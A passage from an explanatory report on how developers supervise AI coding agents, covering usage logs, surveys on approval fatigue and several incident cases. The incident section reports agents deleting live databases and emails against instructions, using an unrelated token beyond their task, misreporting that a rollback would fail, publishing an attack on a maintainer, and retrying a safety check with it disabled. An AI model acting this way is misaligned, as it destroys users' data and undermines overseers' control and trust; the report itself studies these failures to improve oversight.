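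Raida and Hou also inferred the roles from account names. They counted a commit as the agent's if its author, committer or message contained a word such as "claude", "codex" or "bot". An agent that runs on a developer's own computer can commit under the developer's name, and its code would then count as human work unless the message mentions the agent. In some of the 78.9%, the person may therefore have reviewed the change but written none of it. Raida and Hou give no rate for changes that nobody reviewed, because all five patterns they report include at least one reviewer. A recorded review may be anything from an hour's reading to a one-word comment.

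The data are from May to July 2025, when the median project had only one or two such pull requests in three months. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, many of which were built almost entirely with them. Review habits may have changed as much as agent use, as they did at the company that doubled its pull requests.

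### Several agents at once

Johnston and colleagues used OpenAI's records to measure how many people ran Codex agents in parallel during the week before June 11, 2026. They counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users at organizations other than OpenAI never ran two at once. Most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own employees, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

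The fan-out formula may explain why parallel work is uncommon outside OpenAI. If an agent works for 45 seconds per turn and then needs two minutes of the user's attention, the fan-out is under 1.4, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting for the user. OpenAI's employees also have unlimited use of the tool and colleagues who share their methods, so they are a poor guide to other workplaces.

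These figures are peaks, so a user with a single 31-second overlap in a week counts as running two agents. They also don't show whether all the agents were doing useful work. Three out of five could be repeating a mistake that nobody has noticed.

Total running time better shows how thinly people spread their attention. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours, all of which one person could in principle watch. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Some of that time was spent waiting for commands to finish. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only supervising these agents would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work, including time to read the output.

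## What developers report about supervising and fatigue

A usage log can show when a developer answered a prompt, but researchers have to ask developers whether they read it, how tired they were and what they had been doing beforehand. The answers can cover months of real work, which no laboratory session does, but the answers also depend on what developers notice, remember and are willing to admit.

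### Who answered the survey

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited some through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person could receive $6.

They received 583 submissions and rejected nearly two-thirds of them.

| | Social media and referrals | Prolific |
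|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 492 | 91 |
| Kept | 124 (25%) | 79 (87%) |

The researchers first rejected 122 responses for reasons such as unfinished surveys, duplicates and failed attention checks. Five respondents had identified themselves as bots or language models. The researchers then removed 251 people in the social media group who had finished in under 13 minutes, although the survey should take 20 to 30. They rejected another seven responses after reading the answers closely, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

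The time limit is the most debatable step, since a quick reader could finish honestly in 12 minutes. But it probably didn't create the main results, because they pointed in the same direction in both groups and the limit excluded no Prolific participants.

A bigger limitation is that everyone in the sample was using agents at the time, half of them daily. The survey missed developers who had tried agents and stopped using them, so it probably makes agents look more helpful than they are for developers in general.

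### How much autonomy people grant

Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and average differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

The activity could still matter a great deal to each developer. If half let agents test freely but supervised documentation closely, and the other half did the opposite, the two activities would have the same average. Patterns like this, along with measurement error, make up the remaining 70.3%. Some of the 27.6% may come from people who pick high numbers on any scale.

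Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 448 Microsoft developers said they would accept less autonomy on work whose outcome they were responsible for. Their own survey covered how much autonomy developers actually grant. That may depend more on habit than on the stakes, especially when a tool applies one permission setting to a whole session.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

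The survey also covered seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 67% among the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a developer's care with code is a poor predictor of their care with permission prompts.

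The 61% would include even a developer who often approves web searches without close review but studies every deletion. Across the whole sample, the share who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible, so the survey, unlike the planted-command experiment, can't show how many of these approvals were mistakes.

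People who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Those who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

### Why knowing about incidents went with less care

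Nearly three-quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 respondents who reported no incidents or concerns.

Hearing about an incident seems unlikely to make people careless, and the survey gives little reason to think it does. Wu and colleagues asked about incidents and carelessness at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Approving everything quickly may lead to more trouble. Heavy users also see more prompts and more problems, such as passwords written into an agent's code.

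After the researchers adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents, the odds of often approving without close review were 2.8 times as high among people who knew of an incident. The adjustment barely weakened the association, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.8. The adjustment also treated a developer who answers three prompts a day the same as one who answers a hundred, because both count as "daily use". It did not include deadlines or the type of work, which could matter too.

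A researcher could test the effect directly by telling a random half of a group about a real incident and then recording how everyone answers prompts. Until someone does, the survey mainly shows that the same person can be both aware and careless.

### From planning to verification

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise. Unlike a survey, this didn't limit them to the options on a form. The researchers started from Sheridan's five-stage model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, and revised it into seven stages. The last column shows how each stage applies to the ticket company's bug.

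| Stage | What the developer does | The receipt bug |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and what counts as success | Writes the request and adds refund emails to the plan |
| Monitor | Follows the work and sometimes sends corrections | Notices the altered sales report |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Answers email, reads a design document, goes to a meeting |
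| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Reads the 41 changed lines |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Would ask it to handle customers with no time zone |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Would reword one line of a receipt |
| Update assets | Saves lessons in files that will guide later work | Would add a rule to leave the sales report alone |

The stages form loops. After teaching, the developer returns to monitoring or waiting and then reviews again. A fundamental problem can send the work back to planning.

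In Sheridan's model, the operator plans first and then teaches the machine by translating the plan into commands it can carry out. A coding agent can work directly from a written plan, so the first round of teaching becomes part of planning. The participants insisted that waiting was different from monitoring, although people moved between the two in a single turn. One participant read the agent's output for a while, left to do something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong.

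Park and colleagues showed the participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work. People probably also monitor more and watch fewer videos when a researcher is observing them.

The researchers then looked for the seven stages in 102 Reddit threads. Some developers planned in great detail so they could leave agents alone for longer, and one reported leaving them for days. Others had one agent review another's work. One periodically rewrote a risky function by hand to keep a mental map of the system. The researchers had picked the threads with the most passages about supervision, so the threads show the range of practices but not how common each one is.

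*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a similar process, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. That order partly reflects the structure of the interviews, in which the researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work.

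The most useful part of the study is its account of how people shorten their reviews.

- They judge the code by the plan, assuming that the agent followed it.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the summary, the explanations or the code for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the technology themselves.

One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. These shortcuts save time, but the agent may have departed from its plan, the tests may omit the important case, and two agents may make the same mistake. How much people reviewed also depended on the job. One participant read and approved every line in serious work on larger systems, while another let the agent work freely on prototypes.

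The studies differ on how much people watch agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their participants rarely watched. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In a third study, 10 of 12 daily users said they often watched.

Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the developers interviewed in 2025 gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly. The questions also differed, and someone who glances at the screen twice in ten minutes could honestly give either answer. None of the three studies timed how long developers watched. Developers who do watch can also miss problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code.

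Developers step in most often because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. In the survey, 65% had intervened for this reason, 51% because the agent changed more than they had requested, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Some developers in the 2025 interviews found that corrections during a run didn't work well, and one preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. A year later, a developer on Reddit found that a little pushback was enough. The agents may have improved in between, or the two developers may have had different problems.

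### Where the freed attention goes

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed those 12 daily users, who worked in engineering, design and research at a large technology company. Eleven switched to another work task while an agent ran, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They found it hard to choose a suitable activity because a run could last five seconds or an hour. Staying with the agent felt like wasted time, but people who left sometimes got absorbed in something else and stayed away longer than they intended.

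The researchers then recorded 16 other people, half making web apps and half making videos with AI. Each did one task with the usual tools and one with an extra chat window beside the agent's. The extra chat could answer questions about the unfinished work and listed decisions the agent had made without instructions.

| | Usual tools | With the extra chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
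| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |

One participant used the waits to buy a present, text a partner, check a calendar and deal with email and work messages. People's attention was probably elsewhere for more than 35% of the waiting time, because that figure leaves out time spent in other programs, and someone who stayed on the agent's tab could still have been looking at a phone. The extra chat kept people closer to their task, but it also increased the mental workload they reported. It may have led them to think usefully during time they would otherwise have wasted, but also to work when they would otherwise have rested.

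Other developers choose to fill the time with more work. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one says they used to do one thing at a time and now do two or three while waiting for AI. Another gets low-priority tasks done in the background while working on more important ones, and a third spends more time on design decisions.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own organization who regularly ran several agents at once. The participants usually started one agent because they were waiting for another, and eight typically ran three. One who ran five or six was nearly always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and compared it to coding full-time again. All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Some had not noticed that an agent was waiting for an answer.

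These 14 developers took part because they had a lot of experience with parallel agents, which makes them unlike most Codex users in OpenAI's logs.

Rest is the least documented use of waiting time. One of the developers watched by Park and colleagues mentioned YouTube, and a participant in the interviews by Pu and colleagues argued that software needn't fill every gap. But waiting may not be very restful when the agent might need an answer, and people who switched away described a state between work and rest. No one has followed developers through whole working days to see how they divide the time. The ticket developer didn't rest during the 44 minutes, but spent them on email, a document and a meeting.

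### Two accounts of parallel agents

The blogger and programmer Simon Willison was sceptical of parallel agents at first, because reviewing even one agent's code was hard enough. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, describes a compromise. Willison still reviews only one significant change at a time, but gives other agents jobs that need little review:

- trying out a library to see whether an idea works
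- explaining how part of an existing system works
- small repairs, such as fixing a warning
- changes that Willison has already specified in detail.

The last kind is easier to review because the person has already decided what the code should do and how. The experiments on silent defects suggest some caution, because an agent can still misread a specification in a case its author didn't think of.

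In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) puts the comfortable maximum for one session at three or four agents, depending on the work's complexity. Osmani finds that the most underestimated strain is the background worry that an agent may be going wrong unseen. Agents' questions also can't wait in a queue the way email can. Osmani now sets the length of a session before starting, and for a two-hour session with three agents chooses tasks whose results each take at most half an hour to review.

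If those agents each ran for two hours, the fan-out formula would allow five. Osmani's lower number leaves some room for irregular interruptions, which the formula leaves out. In the formula, a person's fifth hour of supervision also counts the same as the first. Osmani recalls Willison saying that four parallel agents are enough to wipe a person out by 11 in the morning.

These accounts come from two people who are both unusually interested in the tools, and nobody measured how well either reviewed code with two agents or with six. Osmani treats falling confidence in the accepted code as the sign that a person has reached their limit for that session, and advises narrowing each agent's task before cutting the number of agents. That sign may be unreliable, because most people who missed a silent defect in the laboratory remained confident.

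The change can feel like a loss even when more work gets done. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) recounts a conversation between the programmers Kent Beck and Keith Adams. Adams missed being deeply immersed in a problem and compared working with agents to being an air-traffic controller, with constant interruptions.

### Less work, but more tiring work

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people, and 83% said agents had reduced their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of all respondents reported both the reduced workload and this level of mental demand.

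That overlap is about what we would expect if the two answers were unrelated, since 83% of 63% is 52%. People who found supervision demanding were nearly as likely as anyone else to say that agents saved them work. Both answers can be true if an agent takes over six easy hours of work and leaves two hard ones. The things most people found demanding were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the work was correct and complete (57%).

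Half the respondents also admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were slightly more likely to do this. Tired people may approve more code they don't understand, or not understanding the code may make supervising agents harder.

People may also misjudge how much effort using AI takes. In the code comprehension experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, the extra workload from using AI persisted after the researchers took the AI away. The researchers point out that AI assistants are designed to seem effortless, while people expect a complicated new programming tool to be demanding.

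Responsibility is one reason the work can remain tiring. A practitioner in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described checking AI output line by line because they were accountable for it. The same person felt they needed to do more because AI made it possible.

The best-known figures on this kind of fatigue come from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's mental capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point. ITPro gives figures of 18% for software engineering and development, 26% for marketing,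 and about 9% for managers and leaders.

The question does not distinguish one bad afternoon from daily exhaustion. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue. The figures for individual professions are less certain than the overall figure. If the survey included 100 software engineers, for example, the plausible range around 18% would be about 12% to 27%.

Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. It gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. The results are therefore about how much checking the work needs, and an agent left alone may not be tiring at all. People in demanding jobs may have more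 AI output to check, and they would report more fatigue even if the checking had no effect.

*From Gains to Strains* (2025) surveyed 442 professional developers and used a statistical model to link AI adoption, job demands, job resources and burnout. The direction of each effect in such a model is an assumption. Even a complex statistical model can't establish, from data collected at one point in time, whether AI tires developers or overworked developers turn to AI.

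### People who do more without being told to

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, followed one American technology company from April to December 2025. The company had about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the researchers spent two days a week on site and held about 40 interviews with people in engineering, design and other departments. (Some accounts call it a study of 200 employees, but that is the size of the company.)

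Employees sped up, handled more kinds of work and spread it over more of the day, in many cases on their own initiative. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old tasks because AI could do them in the background. Willison (2026) recognized the effect and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

The company didn't require anyone to use AI, and the researchers wrote in the Harvard Business Review that doing more work often felt rewarding in itself. At the company that doubled its pull requests, by contrast, the chief technology officer had set the target. Pressure from management therefore can't fully explain the longer hours. But the researchers studied only one company, with no comparison group, and its workload could have grown that year for other reasons.

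Fewer breaks may be part of the explanation. A developer who used to pause while a program compiled can now start another agent, and each extra agent brings more questions to answer and more code to check, even if the developer types less. This fits the accounts above, though none of the studies compared people who filled their waiting time with people who rested.

### People who find it easier or more enjoyable

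Many developers find their work lighter with agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned developers twice, and they consistently described putting less effort into routine coding.

Handing AI the dull parts of a job is probably more restful than handing it the interesting parts and checking the results. Before a field study began, participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) rated statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 4.50 for helping with monotonous tasks, 3.59 for reducing mental effort, and only 2.91 for making them feel more fulfilled. Bedard and colleagues also found that people who used AI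 to replace routine tasks reported less burnout.

About a quarter of the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Respondents who found supervision more demanding tended to be less satisfied, but how demanding they found it was mostly unrelated to how much they enjoyed coding. The typical respondent had used agents for a year, so the enjoyment isn't just the novelty of the first few weeks. But people who had stopped using agents couldn't take part, and they presumably included some who had stopped enjoying them.

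## Cases of agents acting without effective supervision

Nearly three-quarters of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, but a survey can't show how an incident unfolded. A few people have published detailed accounts of incidents they experienced. Most of the facts come from the person who suffered the loss, sometimes with a reply from the company involved.

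### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building a web front end for a database of business contacts. He used a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people create and run software by describing what they want. He told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find all the records gone, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces a post in which he asked whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now", so he apparently wasn't watching when it happened.

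By SaaStr's count, the agent had deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It could do so because the app used one database for both testing and live data, which nobody at SaaStr had realized. The freeze was only an instruction, which Replit's software did not enforce. When Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20, the agent broke it almost immediately.

The agent also told Lemkin that the database couldn't be restored, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide says a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known what he later learned.

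Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company started separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

Some well-known details are less reliable than the deletion itself. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its queries returned no data, but a model can produce a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. SaaStr says that Lemkin gave 11 warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's report, his remark about the 11 warnings follows a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

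### An inbox too large for the instruction

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The request included the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway.

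According to Yue's explanation, which Willison reproduces, the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and the instruction to wait got lost. Anthropic warns that instructions can be lost this way in long Claude Code sessions. Yue wasn't certain this was the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files before the incident, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

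Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and tried to stop it from her phone.

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | Asks what is going on |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept going until Yue ran to the computer and shut down its processes. According to a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer, the word "stop" on its own would have aborted the run, but Yue never sent that word alone. She had noticed the problem but couldn't correct it in time because she apparently didn't know the wording the stop command required.

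Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. This resembles automation complacency, but she was paying attention during the run. Her overconfidence affected an earlier decision, to give the agent access to an inbox that mattered.

Retellings may have exaggerated the loss. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, but in Ahmed (2026), *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, a speaker at a technology conference says the agent deleted the entire inbox. One of the agent's commands was meant to spare recent messages and those on a list to keep. The accounts don't establish whether Yue got the emails back. They quote the agent's apology and its promise to seek approval in future, but no official response from the OpenClaw project. PC Gamer notes that the story might not be real.

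### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

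1. The agent found that some login credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command, which ran without any request for confirmation.

The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for most people to understand the command and interrupt it.

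Crane doesn't say whether anyone was watching or whether Cursor showed a permission prompt. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete the company's live data. According to Crane, Railway gave customers no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies on Railway's behalf that customers could create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

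Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the full database, which Tom's Hardware also reported, but the founder's account alone gives the impression that three months of data were permanently lost.

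Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the 48-hour delay now applied to both.

Crane calls the agent's written explanation a confession. In it, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requested them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally forbid it. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. The agent could still quote at least one rule afterwards, so that rule hadn't disappeared the way Yue's instruction apparently did.

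### An agent with an absent owner

A coding agent can also cause trouble for people who never chose to use it. In February 2026, an account that seemed to be running OpenClaw opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the pull request discussion. It later posted an apology but kept submitting work to other projects.

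Willison wrote at the time that it wasn't clear whether the agent's owner was paying attention. The owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The original request and the agent's permissions are unknown, and some readers doubted that the agent had acted alone, since an owner could easily have told it to write the post. Shambaugh's code review kept the change out of matplotlib but couldn't prevent the personal attack. To prevent it, the owner would have had to approve posts before publication or give the agent no way to publish them.

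### Three actions that Anthropic's reviewer stopped

Anthropic describes three actions by its own employees' agents that Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked before they could do harm.

- **A leak:** an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer refused, and the user had to decide what to do next.
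- **A mass shutdown:** during a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of specialized chips.
- **An excessive role:** a user requested read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

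Anthropic also keeps a log of incidents in which agents went too far. In the examples it gives, agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure or contents of a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these incidents to the agents being too eager to help.

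Several of these actions began when a routine step failed. Replit's agent got empty results, the PocketOS agent found mismatched credentials, and the agent at Anthropic couldn't upload its report. Anthropic's log also includes an agent that hit a login error and searched for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did, and one that failed a pre-release safety check and retried with the check turned off. A person who can look only occasionally might do better to look when a step fails than at regular intervals. But an agent can go from the failure to the harmful command in seconds, so software would have to pause it until the person can look.

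### Different causes and different controls

The three cases of deletion have different causes, even though each agent did something its user hadn't authorized.

| Possible cause | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | Unlikely, since a freeze leaves little to interpret | Unlikely, since the same request had worked before | Misjudged what the volume contained, but nobody had requested a deletion |
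| Had more access than the task required | Could change live data during testing | Could delete emails, though its task was to suggest deletions | Found a token that could delete live data |
| Lost an instruction | Apparently not | Yes, by Yue's account | Apparently not |
| User approved a prompt without reading it | No sign of this | No sign of this | Not reported |

In the Replit case, the agent seems to have disregarded an instruction it still had. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent admitted ignoring a directive to show all proposed changes first. But the agent may have found that directive again only when Lemkin confronted it, so the screenshots don't prove that it was taking the directive into account when it deleted the records.

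Anthropic's log has clearer examples of misunderstanding. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only those on their own computer, and the agent tried to delete shared branches. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. More precise requests would probably have prevented both mistakes, but they wouldn't have helped Lemkin, whose instruction was already clear.

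None of the cases shows a person approving a dangerous command without scrutiny. Approval fatigue still matters, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. People may also be less willing to post about a deletion they approved themselves. But paying closer attention to prompts can't prevent incidents in which no prompt appears.

Limiting the agent's access would have prevented all three deletions, whether or not anyone was watching. Replit's agent needed only a test database, OpenClaw only permission to read the inbox, and the token at PocketOS only the power to change domains. But it is hard to know when a limit is missing. Lemkin didn't know that he had one database rather than two, and PocketOS didn't know how much its token could do.

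A permission prompt would have had a different effect in each case. Lemkin was away, so the agent would have had to wait. Yue was following the work on her phone and would almost certainly have refused. At PocketOS, someone reading the prompt carefully could have objected that nobody had requested a deletion. But the command identified the volume by a string of characters and did not indicate that it held live data, so a developer who shared the agent's belief that the volume belonged to staging might have approved it.

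An automated reviewer could also have helped. Claude Code's reviewer has rules against mass deletion and searching for other tokens, although it sometimes misses such actions. In Yue's case, a reviewer might have lost the same instruction the agent did, so a fixed rule against deleting email would have been safer.

A delay before permanent deletion would have spared PocketOS a weekend of rebuilding bookings, though it wouldn't have stopped any of the agents. Lemkin already had a way to undo the damage and nearly didn't use it because the agent told him it wouldn't work. People therefore need to find out before an incident, and from a source other than the agent, what they can undo.

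Other controls might also have stopped the three actions at Anthropic. A network boundary could have blocked the public site, permissions limited to a user's own jobs could have protected the training runs, and cloud settings could have stopped the agent from granting full control. Anthropic doesn't say which of these controls were in place, so we don't know how many of the actions would have succeeded without the reviewer.

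### Why the cases give no rate

One documented case is enough to show that an agent can delete a live database against its user's wishes. To estimate how often this happens, we would need to know how many incidents occurred and how many sessions could have led to one.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, so its list may not be neutral, but even a neutral list wouldn't give a rate. For illustration, if agents ran 10 million sessions in the period covered, the listed cases would amount to one in about 53,000 sessions. If only one incident in 100 had become public, the real rate would be one in about 530. Neither figure estimates the risk, because the number of sessions is invented and nobody knows what share of incidents become public.

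Publicized incidents also aren't typical. They tend to involve obvious damage, such as a missing database, rather than errors like a wrong date on a receipt, which may go unnoticed for months. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, partly because her job is to make AI safe, and Crane invited reporters to get in touch. A developer who loses an afternoon's work to an agent may tell only a colleague. Some published stories can't be confirmed. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, from September 2026, relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is poor evidence even that the deletion happened.

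Reports of prevented incidents are also selective, because the company decides which ones to publish. Anthropic chose its three examples to explain why it was making auto mode the default. They do not show how many harmful actions the reviewer missed or how much useful work it blocked by mistake.

A company could estimate the rate by having people check a random sample of sessions for unwanted actions, whether or not the user had complained. It would need to report every harmful action in the sample, including those that its reviewer or the user had approved. For something as rare as the loss of a live database, the sample would have to be very large. If the rate were one in 50,000 sessions, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no such loss.

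## Who is in control when no one approves each step

Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing, and Yue told OpenClaw to wait, but neither instruction kept them in control. People who write about agents disagree about what would have. Some think users are in control if they can step in when it matters. Others want a person to approve any action with serious consequences before the agent takes it.

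### Stepping in or signing off

In its study of usage logs, Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require approving every action, but means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises policymakers not to require such approval, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Osmani describes a similar role in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, where people who direct many agents mostly step in when something goes wrong. He calls this "management by exception".

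Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts can make people less safe. Frustrated users switch off the sandbox, write rules that allow too much, or approve commands they don't understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself, with the protections turned off, without approval.

Anthropic cites Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk rises with autonomy. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue for deliberate friction, or points where people can inspect, challenge, redirect or stop an agent's work. They think ordinary approval prompts can give the appearance of supervision without the substance, and that a pause button is useless to someone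 who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In their view, people need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to act in time.

Both sides oppose approval prompts that nobody reads, and they want users to see what agents are doing. They disagree about how to handle the few actions that could do serious harm.

Stepping in works poorly when harm happens quickly. A developer who glances at the screen every ten minutes has a 1.5% chance of looking during a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. A sandbox or an automated reviewer might block such a command, but that protection doesn't depend on the user's ability to step in.

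Authorization is difficult because somebody has to decide which actions are consequential. Gomes and McPeak point out that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. If the software asks about every command, people stop reading the requests. If a model chooses which ones to ask about, the user depends on the model's judgement. Authorization is easier when every risky action has to pass through one place, as purchases do at a checkout.

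Better prompts may also help, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but people might read even a good prompt less closely if nearly every request were harmless.

Prompts may also have benefits that catch rates don't measure. A new user who has approved 30 commands has at least seen what an agent does on their computer. The experiments counted blocked commands, so they don't show what people learn from the ones they approve.

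An approval also records who agreed to an action, which helps to assign responsibility, but not always fairly. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. When someone has already answered 50 prompts, another approval is weak evidence that they made a decision rather than just clicked.

### Permission for actions nobody foresaw

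Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to reach a goal. Anyone who delegates discretion permits some steps they haven't thought of. For example, the ticket developer didn't foresee that the agent would need a time-zone library.

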